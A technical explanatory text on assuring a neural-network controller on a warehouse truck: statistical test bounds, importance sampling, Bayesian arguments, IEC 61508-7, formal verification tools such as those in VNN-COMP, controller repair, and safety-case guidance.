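A warehouse's layout and staff change, so the distribution of conditions in operation cannot stay identical to the one tested. A supplier can instead state the range of profiles the claim covers, include the resulting factor in the bound, and monitor the warehouse for conditions outside that range. Zhao and colleagues regard estimating a changing profile as an established problem that still needs new methods for automated vehicles.

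### A fixed controller and a reliable checker

The test results apply only to the network that was tested. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns in its text of TR 5469 that continuously improving a model undermines its verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what testers examined. If the truck's supplier retrains the network after 29 million encounters without a violation, the count restarts at zero for the new network.

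A supplier makes a more subtle error if it tests several networks and keeps one that passes. Suppose 20 candidates all have a violation rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ per encounter. Each has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 million encounters without a violation, so the chance that at least one of them passes is 64 per cent. The supplier should choose the network first and then test it on new random encounters.

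The formula is also valid only if the checker detects every violation. If it misses a random half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it misses all violations of one kind, the tests provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs. Ladkin and Littlewood add that one failure can hide another. On the truck, for example, a simulated brake fault might stop a run just before the network would have given a forbidden command.

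### Faults that random tests miss

Suppose the network errs in one particular group of situations, which makes up one encounter in 100,000. The chance that 100,000 random tests miss the whole group is

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a controller commits a violation in one of every 100,000 encounters with a person, testers who run 100,000 independent tests have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no violation. At the same rate in service, a fleet that meets five million people a year would produce about 50 violations a year.

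Zhao and colleagues use this kind of fault region to calculate the benefit of testing and repair. If engineers remove the region whenever a test finds it, the average violation probability that remains after t tests is q(1 − q)ᵗ, where q is the region's original probability. In the example, this is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. It is small because tests usually find common regions, and the very rare regions they miss do little harm. The formula assumes that a repair removes the fault without creating another, which is doubtful for a neural network.

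Dividing the tests among kinds of encounter can raise or lower the chance of finding the faulty region. Suppose testers split the 100,000 tests equally among 100 kinds of encounter, 1,000 for each, and the faulty region lies entirely within one kind.

| Share of real encounters that are of this kind | Chance that random tests miss the fault | Chance that equal division misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
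| 10 per cent | 37 per cent | 90 per cent |

Equal division works well for the rare kind because it provides 1,000 tests instead of about 100, but it gives the common kind only 1,000 instead of about 10,000. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding many such faults may look like progress but hardly improves reliability. A supplier therefore cannot judge the truck's safety from the number of faults it has fixed.

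### Importance sampling

Importance sampling runs dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for the difference. If an encounter x has probability f(x) in the operating profile and g(x) in the tests, each violation counts with the weight

w(x) = f(x)/g(x)

The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of all violations divided by the number of tests.

Suppose 2 per cent of real encounters take place on a wet floor. Testers run 10,000 simulations, half of them on a wet floor. The weight of a wet encounter is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the weight of a dry one is 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If they find 20 violations, all on wet floors, the estimate is

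20 × 0.04/10,000 = 0.00008

or eight violations in 100,000 encounters. Random tests would need about 250,000 encounters to produce 20 violations, so this method is 25 times faster. The gain is larger for rarer conditions. If violations occurred only with the most slippery floor, a full load and the darkest clothing, a combination that occurs in one encounter in 50,000, using it in half the tests would make them 25,000 times faster.

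In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues reported gains of this size. They trained simulated road users to challenge an automated car at critical moments, which they found made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The estimate can look precise and still be far too low. In the truck example, the 20 violations give a statistical error of about 22 per cent. But the 5,000 dry tests without a violation only show that the rate on dry floors is below 0.0006, so violations there could outnumber those on wet floors by seven to one.

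The result is worse when the tests almost never reach a dangerous region. Suppose the network makes a mistake when someone steps out between two parked trucks, which happens in one real encounter in 10,000 but in only one test in 10 million. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that 10,000 tests include no such encounter, and the results would not show that it was missing. If one does occur, its weight of 1,000 raises the estimate from 0.00008 to 0.1.

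Testers can keep every weight at or below 10 by drawing a tenth of the tests from the operating profile. But if no test produces a violation, the only bound that holds wherever the faults may be is about 30/n, ten times weaker than the 3/n from ordinary random tests. Importance sampling is therefore good for measuring a known weakness, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed to show that no unknown weakness exists.

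### Three papers on the limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that tests could not support claims of very low software failure rates. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which engineers associate with critical aircraft functions, the zero-failure formula requires three billion hours, or 342,000 years, of testing without a failure.

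Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around this problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as developers correct faults. These models still need too much testing to reach such low failure rates, and Zhao and colleagues warn that they are especially problematic for highly reliable software. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program that vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both would fail together once in 100 million demands. Testing the independence assumption directly would take 300 million demands, so this method also needs too much testing. Whether failures are independent is also a question for a learned controller and its guard.

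Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose the observer starts with no preference for any failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t/(t + s)

so the chance of surviving as long again is only one half. If the truck's network completes 30,000 hours without a violation, the chance that a fleet then completes 500,000 hours without one is 5.7 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice. They concluded that combining it with tests helps, but not enough to reach the highest levels.

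Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper concluded that the industry needs other ways to demonstrate safety and regulations that can adapt.

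Fast simulation answers the part of these arguments about testing time, but physical evidence is still needed to show that the simulator predicts violations correctly.

The arguments are also weaker at modest targets. A low-demand function at SIL 2 needs only 299 demands without a violation. Ladkin and Littlewood nevertheless see significant obstacles to relying on tests alone from SIL 2 upwards. For a low-demand function at SIL 2, showing that the tests meet the conditions is harder than running enough of them.

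### Bayesian replies

Less of the evidence has to come from the tests if engineers can also use what they knew beforehand. In Bayesian inference, they start with a prior, a distribution of how likely they consider each violation rate before the tests. They multiply the prior probability of each rate by the probability of getting the test results at that rate, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

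A complete prior is hard to justify because it must assign a probability to every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, engineers state the beliefs they can defend, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and report the least favourable result.

Suppose the truck's engineers believe with probability θ that the violation rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per encounter, and say nothing about the remaining probability. They want to show that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷. The least favourable prior puts θ exactly at 10⁻⁸ and the rest just above 10⁻⁷, where a clean result is still as likely as possible. After n clean encounters, their confidence in the claim is at least

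θA/(θA + (1 − θ)B)

where A = (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ and B = (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ are the chances of a clean result at the two rates.

| Prior confidence θ | Clean encounters needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 8.3 million |
| 50 per cent | 32.7 million |
| 10 per cent | 57.1 million |

The ordinary formula requires 30 million encounters. The conservative method requires about a quarter of that if the engineers start with strong prior confidence, but slightly more than 30 million if they start with even odds. It therefore saves tests only if the engineers have good evidence before testing.

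Confidence that the software has no faults helps even more with predictions. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure of this before testing. After n encounters without a violation, the chance of another n without one is at least 97 per cent, whatever they assume about the violation rate if the software does have faults. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no such evidence, could claim only 50 per cent. Ladkin and Littlewood mention research that combines test results with evidence that the software has no faults in this way.

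The prior evidence must come from outside the tests, or the engineers would count the same results twice. It could include the service record of similar networks, or a proof that covers part of the network's input range. To turn a service record into a probability of 90 per cent, the engineers would need to know how many comparable networks had met such a target. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2022) complains that almost no empirical research of this kind exists even for ordinary software. Zhao and colleagues consider finding suitable priors for automated vehicles an open, case-specific problem.

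Bayesian methods do not remove the simulator gap either. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁸, and 300 paired tests then show no miss. A true rate just above 10⁻⁷ would still give a 99.997 per cent chance of seeing no miss, so the tests leave the engineers' confidence at 90 per cent, and nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior.

### What IEC 61508-7 says about tests and service records

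The first edition of IEC 61508-7, the part of the standard that describes techniques, presents probabilistic testing as a way to obtain a numerical failure rate for software (IEC, 2000). It also states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult in practice. Annex D gives the formulas. It is informative, so it contains guidance rather than requirements, and it addresses existing software with a record of use.

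A new network for the truck has no such record, but Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the mathematics is the same for any software. For functions that act on demand, IEC lists five conditions:

- The tests have the same distribution as real demands.
- The runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
- An adequate mechanism detects any failures.
- There are more than 100 tests.
- No test fails.

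The annex's table requires ten times as many tests as the one above because it uses the lower limit of each SIL band instead of the upper one. For SIL 2 at 95 per cent confidence, it gives 3,000 demands or 30 million hours. Three million hours without a violation are enough to show that a function is within SIL 2, but not that it meets the band's lower limit. A supplier who cites the annex should therefore state which limit the tests support.

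Operating experience can replace or supplement tests under the same formulas. IEC allows suppliers to add up the hours from several sites if the software version is identical, the operating profile is similar and there is an effective system for reporting failures. After enough successful use, software developed for SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 this way. A "similar" profile is a weaker condition than the identical distribution that Ladkin and Littlewood require, and the effect of the wet floors on the truck's bound shows how much the difference can matter.

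The annex also covers tests spread evenly over the input range, which check where a function's thresholds lie. With two inputs, 10,000 tests locate a threshold to within 1 per cent of the range. The number of tests needed rises with each input, so the truck's six encounter parameters would need 10¹² tests for the same accuracy. Jones understands why tests would be distributed in proportion to use but questions why the annex switches to an even spread here.

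Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, criticises the 2010 edition for recommending the approach particularly for operating systems. The hourly formula assumes that the chance of failure in the next moment does not depend on how long the system has run. An operating system is unlikely to fail in the microseconds after it starts, but it may be certain to fail once a fatal sequence of events is under way. Treating each session from start to shutdown as one test avoids this problem, but then almost no session repeats, and nobody can show that future sessions will have the same distribution as past ones. The truck's short encounters are much better suited to the formula.

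As Ladkin notes, IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical limits for software, so a supplier does not have to produce a reliability figure. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the software inherits a reliability requirement from the function it serves, and that demonstrating that the software meets it should be routine, although they know of very few cases where anyone has done so adequately.

The third edition of IEC 61508-7, still in development, may change the guidance. Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, lists a revised Annex D on software "proven in use", with new wording, explanations and examples.

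## Proving mathematically that no forbidden command occurs

Tests check a finite number of inputs, so the statistical bound on the violation rate never reaches zero. Formal verification treats the trained network as a mathematical function and tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, including those between test points. A proof can cover every combination of the truck's distance readings without running the network on any of them.

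A proof that no input in the region leads to a forbidden command also holds for every operating profile, because it does not depend on how often the warehouse produces each input.

### Commands and trajectories

The basic property is

for all x in region X, the command π(x) is not in F(x)

where π(x) is the network's command in state x. The truck's network receives sensor readings, so engineers define X as ranges of readings and use the stricter F(x) for measured states. X could contain every input with a speed of 1.9 to 2 m/s, a load of up to 1,000 kg, a middle beam that reads 2 to 2.5 m, and any readings from the other nineteen beams. Holding speed is forbidden throughout this region, even on a dry floor.

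The closed-loop property is that the truck never reaches the hazard from any starting state in a given set. It concerns a whole sequence of states, so proving it requires equations for the truck's motion in addition to the network. Neither property implies the other. A network that avoids every immediately harmful command can still drive the truck into a state where all commands are harmful. The closed-loop property can also hold for a network that gives forbidden commands, if it gives them only in states that the truck never reaches.

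Under the truck's recoverability rule, every permitted command leaves enough room for the independent stop. If engineers prove that the network gives only permitted commands whenever the truck has that room, and the braking model is correct, they have also proved that the truck stops short of a stationary person. They can then check single commands instead of following the truck through hundreds of cycles.

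### Interval bounds by hand

A network with two neurons is small enough to check on paper. Suppose the truck's speed is fixed and the only input is the gap d to a person, in metres:

h₁ = max(0, 2d − 4)

h₂ = max(0, 2d − 4.2)

a = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The function max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU) and is common in neural networks. The engineers want to prove that the truck always brakes when d is between 2 and 3, so any a ≥ 0 is forbidden in that range.

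Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range:

1. 2d − 4 lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. 2d − 4.2 lies between −0.2 and 1.8, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.8.
3. The smallest possible a is 0 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −2.3, and the largest is 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

The range from −2.3 to 1.5 contains both permitted and forbidden commands, so it doesn't show whether a forbidden command can occur. The true maximum is −0.3. Up to 2.1 m, h₂ is zero and the command a rises from −0.5 to −0.3. Beyond 2.1 m, h₁ and h₂ grow at the same rate and a stays at −0.3.

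The bound of 1.5 combines the largest h₁, which occurs at 3 m, with the smallest h₂, which occurs only up to 2.1 m. Evans and Armellin (2026) describe this dependency problem in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent, so subtracting a variable with range 2 to 3 from itself gives −1 to 1 instead of zero.

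### Tighter bounds

One remedy is to split the region and bound each piece separately.

| Number of pieces | Width of each piece | Highest upper bound on a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 m | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.25 m | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.125 m | −0.05 |

With eight pieces, every upper bound is below zero and the proof is complete. Splitting takes much more computation when there are many inputs. The truck's network has 22, and cutting the range of each into eight would produce about 7 × 10¹⁹ pieces. Verification tools therefore split only the pieces that remain undecided, a procedure called branch and bound.

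Another remedy is to keep each neuron as an expression in d instead of reducing it to a range. In this region, h₁ is exactly 2d − 4. The second neuron is never smaller than its own input, so h₂ ≥ 2d − 4.2. Substituting both gives

a ≤ (2d − 4) − (2d − 4.2) − 0.5 = −0.3

The terms in d cancel, and one calculation gives the exact maximum. The result depends on choosing a good lower line for h₂. Any line α(2d − 4.2) with α between 0 and 1 is valid and gives an upper bound of 1.5 − 1.8α. At α = 0 the bound is 1.5, which is no better than plain intervals, and at α = 1 it is −0.3. In a large network, the tool has to search for good values of α at many neurons.

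Tools can also split the problem into cases by whether each neuron's output is zero or positive. Here, two cases cover the whole region. In the first, h₂ is zero, d is at most 2.1, and a is 2d − 4.5. In the second, h₂ is positive and a is exactly −0.3. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a tool must use bounds to rule out most of them without checking each one.

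A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Plain intervals are sound but not complete. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the developers of PyRAT, a French tool, claim it is both sound and complete on ReLU networks.

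### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's best-known test case is a set of 45 small neural networks from ACAS Xu, a variant of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. The networks advise an aircraft which way to turn. Each has five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output. To show that an advisory never occurs in a region of the input space, engineers must prove that its output is never the lowest of the five for any input in that region.

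In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verification tool, along with ten properties of these networks. Later work checked four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, a total of 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished.

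In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each problem, and three of them solved all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample is an input that breaks the property, so engineers can run it through the network to confirm the failure.

### What current tools can verify

Eight teams submitted tools to the competition in 2025, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent.

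The difficulty depends on the region and the way the network was trained as well as on its size.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | What each proof covers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| Artificial camera images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | Small ranges of distance and surroundings | 20 of 21 |
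| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slightly altered versions of one photograph | 160 of 200 |

The control-system set most resembles the truck. Each problem combines a controller, a model of the equipment and a learned function that defines a safe region. The tools must show that this region contains no prohibited state and that the system never leaves it. Half of the twelve problems had counterexamples.

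The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified for it concern altered pixels in individual pictures. The tools can still fail on smaller networks. In a set of 60 problems built from image classifiers that are difficult to verify, the best tool solved 38.

Winther and Fredriksen write that formally verifying deep networks with large numbers of parameters is "not a practical reality". That is still a fair assessment of proving a large camera-based system safe in general, but it is too pessimistic for the truck's network, which is small and takes 22 numbers as input.

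Verification tools can also produce errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94. Some tools include methods that do not produce proofs. SobolBox, for example, can report that a property holds from sampled outputs, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. A supplier therefore has to state which method produced a result, and should preferably confirm it with a second, unrelated tool.

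The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so an assessor might accept its competition results but still ask for more evidence about the tool. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring every tool to output a proof that others can check, which would reduce the need to trust the tool itself.

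### Two spacecraft controllers

Evans and Armellin assessed the closed-loop behaviour of two neural networks that steer simulated spacecraft. They inserted the network into the equations of motion and approximated the result of the whole flight by a polynomial in the starting position. They then bounded the polynomial with interval arithmetic. If the polynomial's estimated error is too large, the method splits the starting region. For a fourth-order polynomial, halving the region reduces the error limit by a factor of 32 (2⁵).

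The first network guides a spacecraft to a target in orbit. It has five hidden layers of 32 neurons and was trained on ten million samples of optimal flights. The starting position varied by up to 55 m in one direction and 150 m in the other. Each flight was scored by its closest approach, which combined the position error, scaled by 5 m, with the velocity error, scaled by 0.01 m/s. The method divided the starting region into 35 pieces and assessed 30 of them as safe, which make up 92.2 per cent of the region. The other five were at the edges.

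The second network, with hidden layers of 64 neurons, steers a spacecraft from Earth to Mars. The spacecraft had to arrive in Mars's sphere of influence, where the planet's gravity dominates, at a relative speed no more than 10 per cent above the highest among 10,000 sampled optimal flights. This time the method needed 478 pieces. In two directions, even the smallest deviation from the planned starting point put the spacecraft in a piece that failed the requirement. The researchers conclude that one could call this controller inadequate for safe operation.

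A piece may fail because the bounds are too wide, so a failed piece doesn't prove a failed flight. The safe results are also weaker than a strict proof, because the researchers estimate the polynomial's error by fitting a curve to the size of its known terms and extrapolating to the next one. The real error could be larger. The method is good at locating weak regions, but a safety claim would need a guaranteed limit on the error.

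### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, engineers could retrain the network, but this may introduce new errors elsewhere. Blocking the last command before the hazard may not help either, since the real mistake can lie many steps earlier. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, propose a method called ReachECO that changes only selected commands. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each:

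1. Calculate a set of boxes that contains every state the system can reach in the next control cycle, including the states it passes through on the way.
2. If a box leads to the hazard, search for a different command that avoids it.
3. If no command does, go back one cycle and search for an earlier change that leaves a safe way forward.
4. Combine the changes so that each cell has exactly one command, as close as possible to the original.
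5. Verify the changed controller again from the first affected cycle.

The researchers prove that any controller the method reports as safe is safe in their model of the equipment. They also prove that the search always ends, though it may end without finding a repair.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to avoid hitting a slower car ahead. The method repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time. When it started with only the definition of a collision and used full braking as the replacement command, it took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6 per cent of the commands. With a complete description of the states in which a collision is unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2 per cent. Retraining the same kind of controller with that description until it passed changed 96.9 per cent.

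The second task was to steer a car around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 random runs without an unsafe state, which by the usual formula bounds its failure rate at about 0.3 per cent. Verification still found a possible collision after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells, some of which the random runs had almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether these cells contained rare real failures or the calculated boxes were too large, but the proof required the repair in either case.

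The third task was docking a spacecraft. In a 2025 competition, no tool had verified the given controller over the full starting region. ReachECO verified three controllers over a larger region in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes, and the most heavily repaired needed changes to 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of its total. The comparison somewhat favours ReachECO, because the competition used a conventional network, and controllers with fixed cells are much easier to verify. All three tasks also have few state variables, and the researchers say larger systems are the main challenge.

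### Camera inputs

For a laser scanner, "a person 2 to 3 m ahead" corresponds to ranges of distance readings. A camera produces hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and no simple formula describes every picture of a person at that distance. Most proofs for image networks therefore start from one photograph and allow each pixel to change slightly. Such a proof covers a little noise in that photograph, but not a picture of the person crouching or wearing a different coat.

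Engineers can also put an image generator in front of the network. In one of the competition's problem sets, the generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, so X is again a simple set of ranges. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce from those ranges. If the generator never produces pictures with reflective film, the proof does not apply to film. Engineers again have to show that the artificial images match real ones.

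Even the truck's scanner has a similar problem. If it misses a person in dark clothing, its readings are the same as for an empty aisle. The proof covers only readings within a region defined by short distances, so it does not cover this case.

### The model of the equipment

A closed-loop proof applies to the real system only if its equations describe that system accurately. Engineers can cover both wet and dry floors by replacing the single braking value with a range, but the reachable boxes then become larger and the proof may fail. Simplifying the equations also limits what a proof covers. In one competition problem set on the stability of a small drone, the designers replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network that approximates them so that more tools could handle the problem. The resulting proofs apply to the approximation rather than directly to the original equations.

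The proof cannot replace the paired tests because, at best, it reduces the simulated violation rate to zero within X and leaves the miss rate unchanged.

### Rounding and compiled code

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. Two programs can also get slightly different totals by adding the same numbers in a different order. In the competition, these discrepancies caused disputes over counterexamples at the boundary of a property. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software version and the type of processor used to check counterexamples. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts repeatable but does not settle which are right.

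The compiled program on the truck can store weights with less precision, which adds further rounding. In the two-neuron network, rounding every constant to the nearest quarter changes only one, from 4.2 to 4.25. This raises the highest command from −0.3 to −0.25 m/s², which is still permitted, but the same increase could push a network whose highest command was −0.04 m/s² over the limit.

Engineers can allow for this by proving a stricter property, such as a ≤ −0.1 instead of a < 0, and then showing that the compiled program's output always differs from the verified network's by less than 0.1. If they show this only by comparing outputs on test inputs, the argument again depends on sampling. They can also verify the rounded weights directly, which leaves only the arithmetic and the compiler to check. Kresse and colleagues avoid most of the problem by using controllers that are exact logic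 circuits, which need no floating-point multiplication. Their repairs are additional circuits that leave every other command unchanged.

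## Assessing the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

By the time the truck's supplier seeks approval, it has a hazard analysis, simulation logs, paired tests, perhaps a proof, and a guard with its own reliability figures. An assessor has to decide whether these show that the truck is safe enough. The supplier therefore presents them as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

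### Claims, evidence and the assumptions between them

SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, sets out the argument as a tree. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims sit below it, one for operation inside the ODD and one for operation outside it. For the first, the supplier argues that it has found the hazardous scenarios, that its concept of safe operation deals with them, and that the design follows this concept at every level, from the whole truck down to the network.

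Black squares on the diagram mark where the argument relies on something that itself needs justification. The claim that the truck deals with every identified hazard is weak support for safety if some hazards were never identified, so a square there marks the need for a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete.

Version 1.1 of SACE, from July 2026, revised the part on verification. A supplier who relies on tests for a requirement has to support three claims:

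- The system passed the tests.
- The tests were sufficient for the operating conditions.
- The testing was trustworthy, and the test platform represents the real system closely enough.

Thirty million simulated encounters without a violation support only the first claim. The second depends on the coverage and the operating profile, and the third on the checker and the paired tests. A proof needs similar support, because the supplier must show that the formal property captures the requirement and that the model represents the truck. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods with caution and combining them with testing.

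SACE leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others. For the truck, SIL 2 provides the numerical target. Hawkins and colleagues add that the people who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it. Engineers would accept the truck's risk on behalf of the warehouse workers, so the safety case should record the engineers' reasons, and the supplier should explain them to the workers.

### What the truck's safety case can claim

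Suppose the supplier has run 30 million simulations without a violation and 300 paired tests without a miss. The paired tests all come from encounters near the limit, which make up one encounter in 1,000. The supplier has also shown that the simulated gap is never wrong by more than 20 cm. With each bound at 97.5 per cent confidence, the simulated violation rate is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter and the miss rate at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the two rates and multiplying by ten encounters an hour gives a real violation rate of at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

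| Design | Claim that the evidence supports | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | No SIL, because the bound is twelve times the highest rate for SIL 1 | The 20 cm limit on simulator error |
| Guard that relies on a low violation rate | SIL 2, at about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour if the guard's PFD is 0.005 | The same limit, and almost no failures shared by network and guard |
| Guard that meets the target alone | SIL 2 for any violation rate | The network cannot disable the guard |

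In the second design, if the guard misses every violation caused by a shared scanner error, such errors can cause at most 0.3 per cent of violations before the total exceeds 10⁻⁶ per hour. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they stay within this limit, testers would need about 1,000 violation episodes with no miss caused by a shared error. A network fit for service produces too few violations for that, so testers would have to provoke them, and provoked violations may have different causes from those that occur in service.

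With the third design, the assessor can concentrate on conventional equipment.

### Keeping the verification plan from the developers

SACE refers machine-learned components to separate guidance. For reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces an argument for the safety case. Because reinforcement learning generates its data during training, the data management stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of data sets. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the controller.

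Imrie and colleagues describe a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions. It succeeded in 60.2 per cent of the developers' 1,000 trials and 60.8 per cent of the verification team's 500 random trials. When the verification team ran 250 more trials with the vehicle starting 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle, success fell to 57.6 per cent, below the requirement. The researchers advise returning to the third stage to reconsider all three plans.

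An assessor should question the passes as well. With 500 trials, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 58 per cent. The failure is also uncertain, because 250 trials give a standard error of 3.1 points. The requirement sets a probability but no confidence level, so the team could only compare an average with a limit.

Developers who learn from the failed test that the vehicle struggles near obstacles will train the next version on starts near obstacles. The verification team then needs new scenarios for the second test, because reusing the old ones would measure how well the controller learned the first test.

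### Questions that expose a weak case

An assessor can check most of the truck's case without understanding the network.

| Question | Check | Sign of a weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Who derived the forbidden commands, and from what? | Pick a hazard and look for its entry, then read the list's revision history | The network's developers shortened the list after a failed test |
| Which state did the checker use? | Replay a run in which the scanner misses a person | The checker reports no violation |
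| Did any test scenario help to train or choose the network? | Compare the random seeds and dates in the training and test logs | The supplier kept no seeds, or one team ran both |
| What did the paired tests cover? | Sort the pairs by floor, load and distance from the limit | All the wet-floor results come from simulation |
| Does the probability claim exceed the physical evidence? | Divide 3 by the number of random pairs | The claim is far below the result, and no other evidence explains the difference |

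A supplier who claims a probability of 10⁻⁷ per encounter based on 300 random pairs needs further physical evidence, such as a measured limit on the simulator's error.

### Retraining until a version passes

Retraining the network until a version passes has the same effect as testing several networks and keeping one that passes. If each unacceptable version has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass exceeds 50 per cent after 14 versions and reaches 64 per cent after 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). The test report for the version that passes would still show 30 million clean encounters and 95 per cent confidence. The assessor therefore needs to know how many versions the supplier tested, including discarded ones.

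This calculation assumes new random encounters for every version. If the supplier reuses the same encounters and trains each version on the failures of the last, each version becomes more likely to pass even if the violation rate in other encounters stays the same. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 suggests keeping training and test data independent through managed procedures, software tools, or separate teams or organisations. Encounters that earlier versions failed can still show whether a known fault has returned, but they cannot count towards the statistical claim.

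The supplier can keep the overall error at 5 per cent by dividing it among the versions before testing starts. If one version has a share α, showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ requires ln(1/α) × 10⁷ clean encounters.

| Rule | Encounters for the first version | Encounters for the twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent for every version | 30 million | 30 million, with an overall error of up to 64 per cent |
| 0.25 per cent each, for at most 20 versions | 60 million | 60 million |
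| Shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, for any number of versions | 37 million | 90 million |

This is feasible in simulation. The thousand computers that finish 30 million encounters in 17 hours would need about two days for 90 million. The number of physical tests grows by the same factors, and those tests are much harder to repeat.

### Dividing the permitted error over a controller's lifetime

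*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses shrinking shares for a series of updates that can continue indefinitely. Its method, Dejavu, uses recordings of the controller already in service to test a candidate trained in simulation before the candidate controls anything real.

The method needs controllers that choose commands with some randomness. Suppose that in one state the current controller brakes with probability 0.5 and holds speed with probability 0.5, while the candidate would brake with probability 0.8. A recorded braking command then gets a weight of 1.6 (0.8/0.5), and a recorded command to hold speed gets a weight of 0.4 (0.2/0.5). Multiplying each recording's cost by the product of its weights, then averaging over all recordings, estimates the average cost the candidate would have incurred.

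Dejavu turns this into an upper bound on the expected cost, and the bound stays valid no matter how often testers check it as data arrive. If the bound falls below the permitted cost, the candidate replaces the current controller.

In the experiments, the permitted chance of ever having an unsafe controller in service is 10 per cent. The initial controller takes 2.5 points, and all later tests share the other 7.5:

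1. The first controller in service receives half of the 7.5 points, or 3.75, for testing its possible successors. The next receives a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on.
2. The first candidate gets half of the 3.75 points, or 1.875. The rest is a reserve.
3. If the first candidate fails, the second gets 0.94 points from the reserve and the third 0.31.
4. If the first candidate passes, its 1.875 points move on to the next test, which also gets 0.83 points from the next share, for a total of 2.71.

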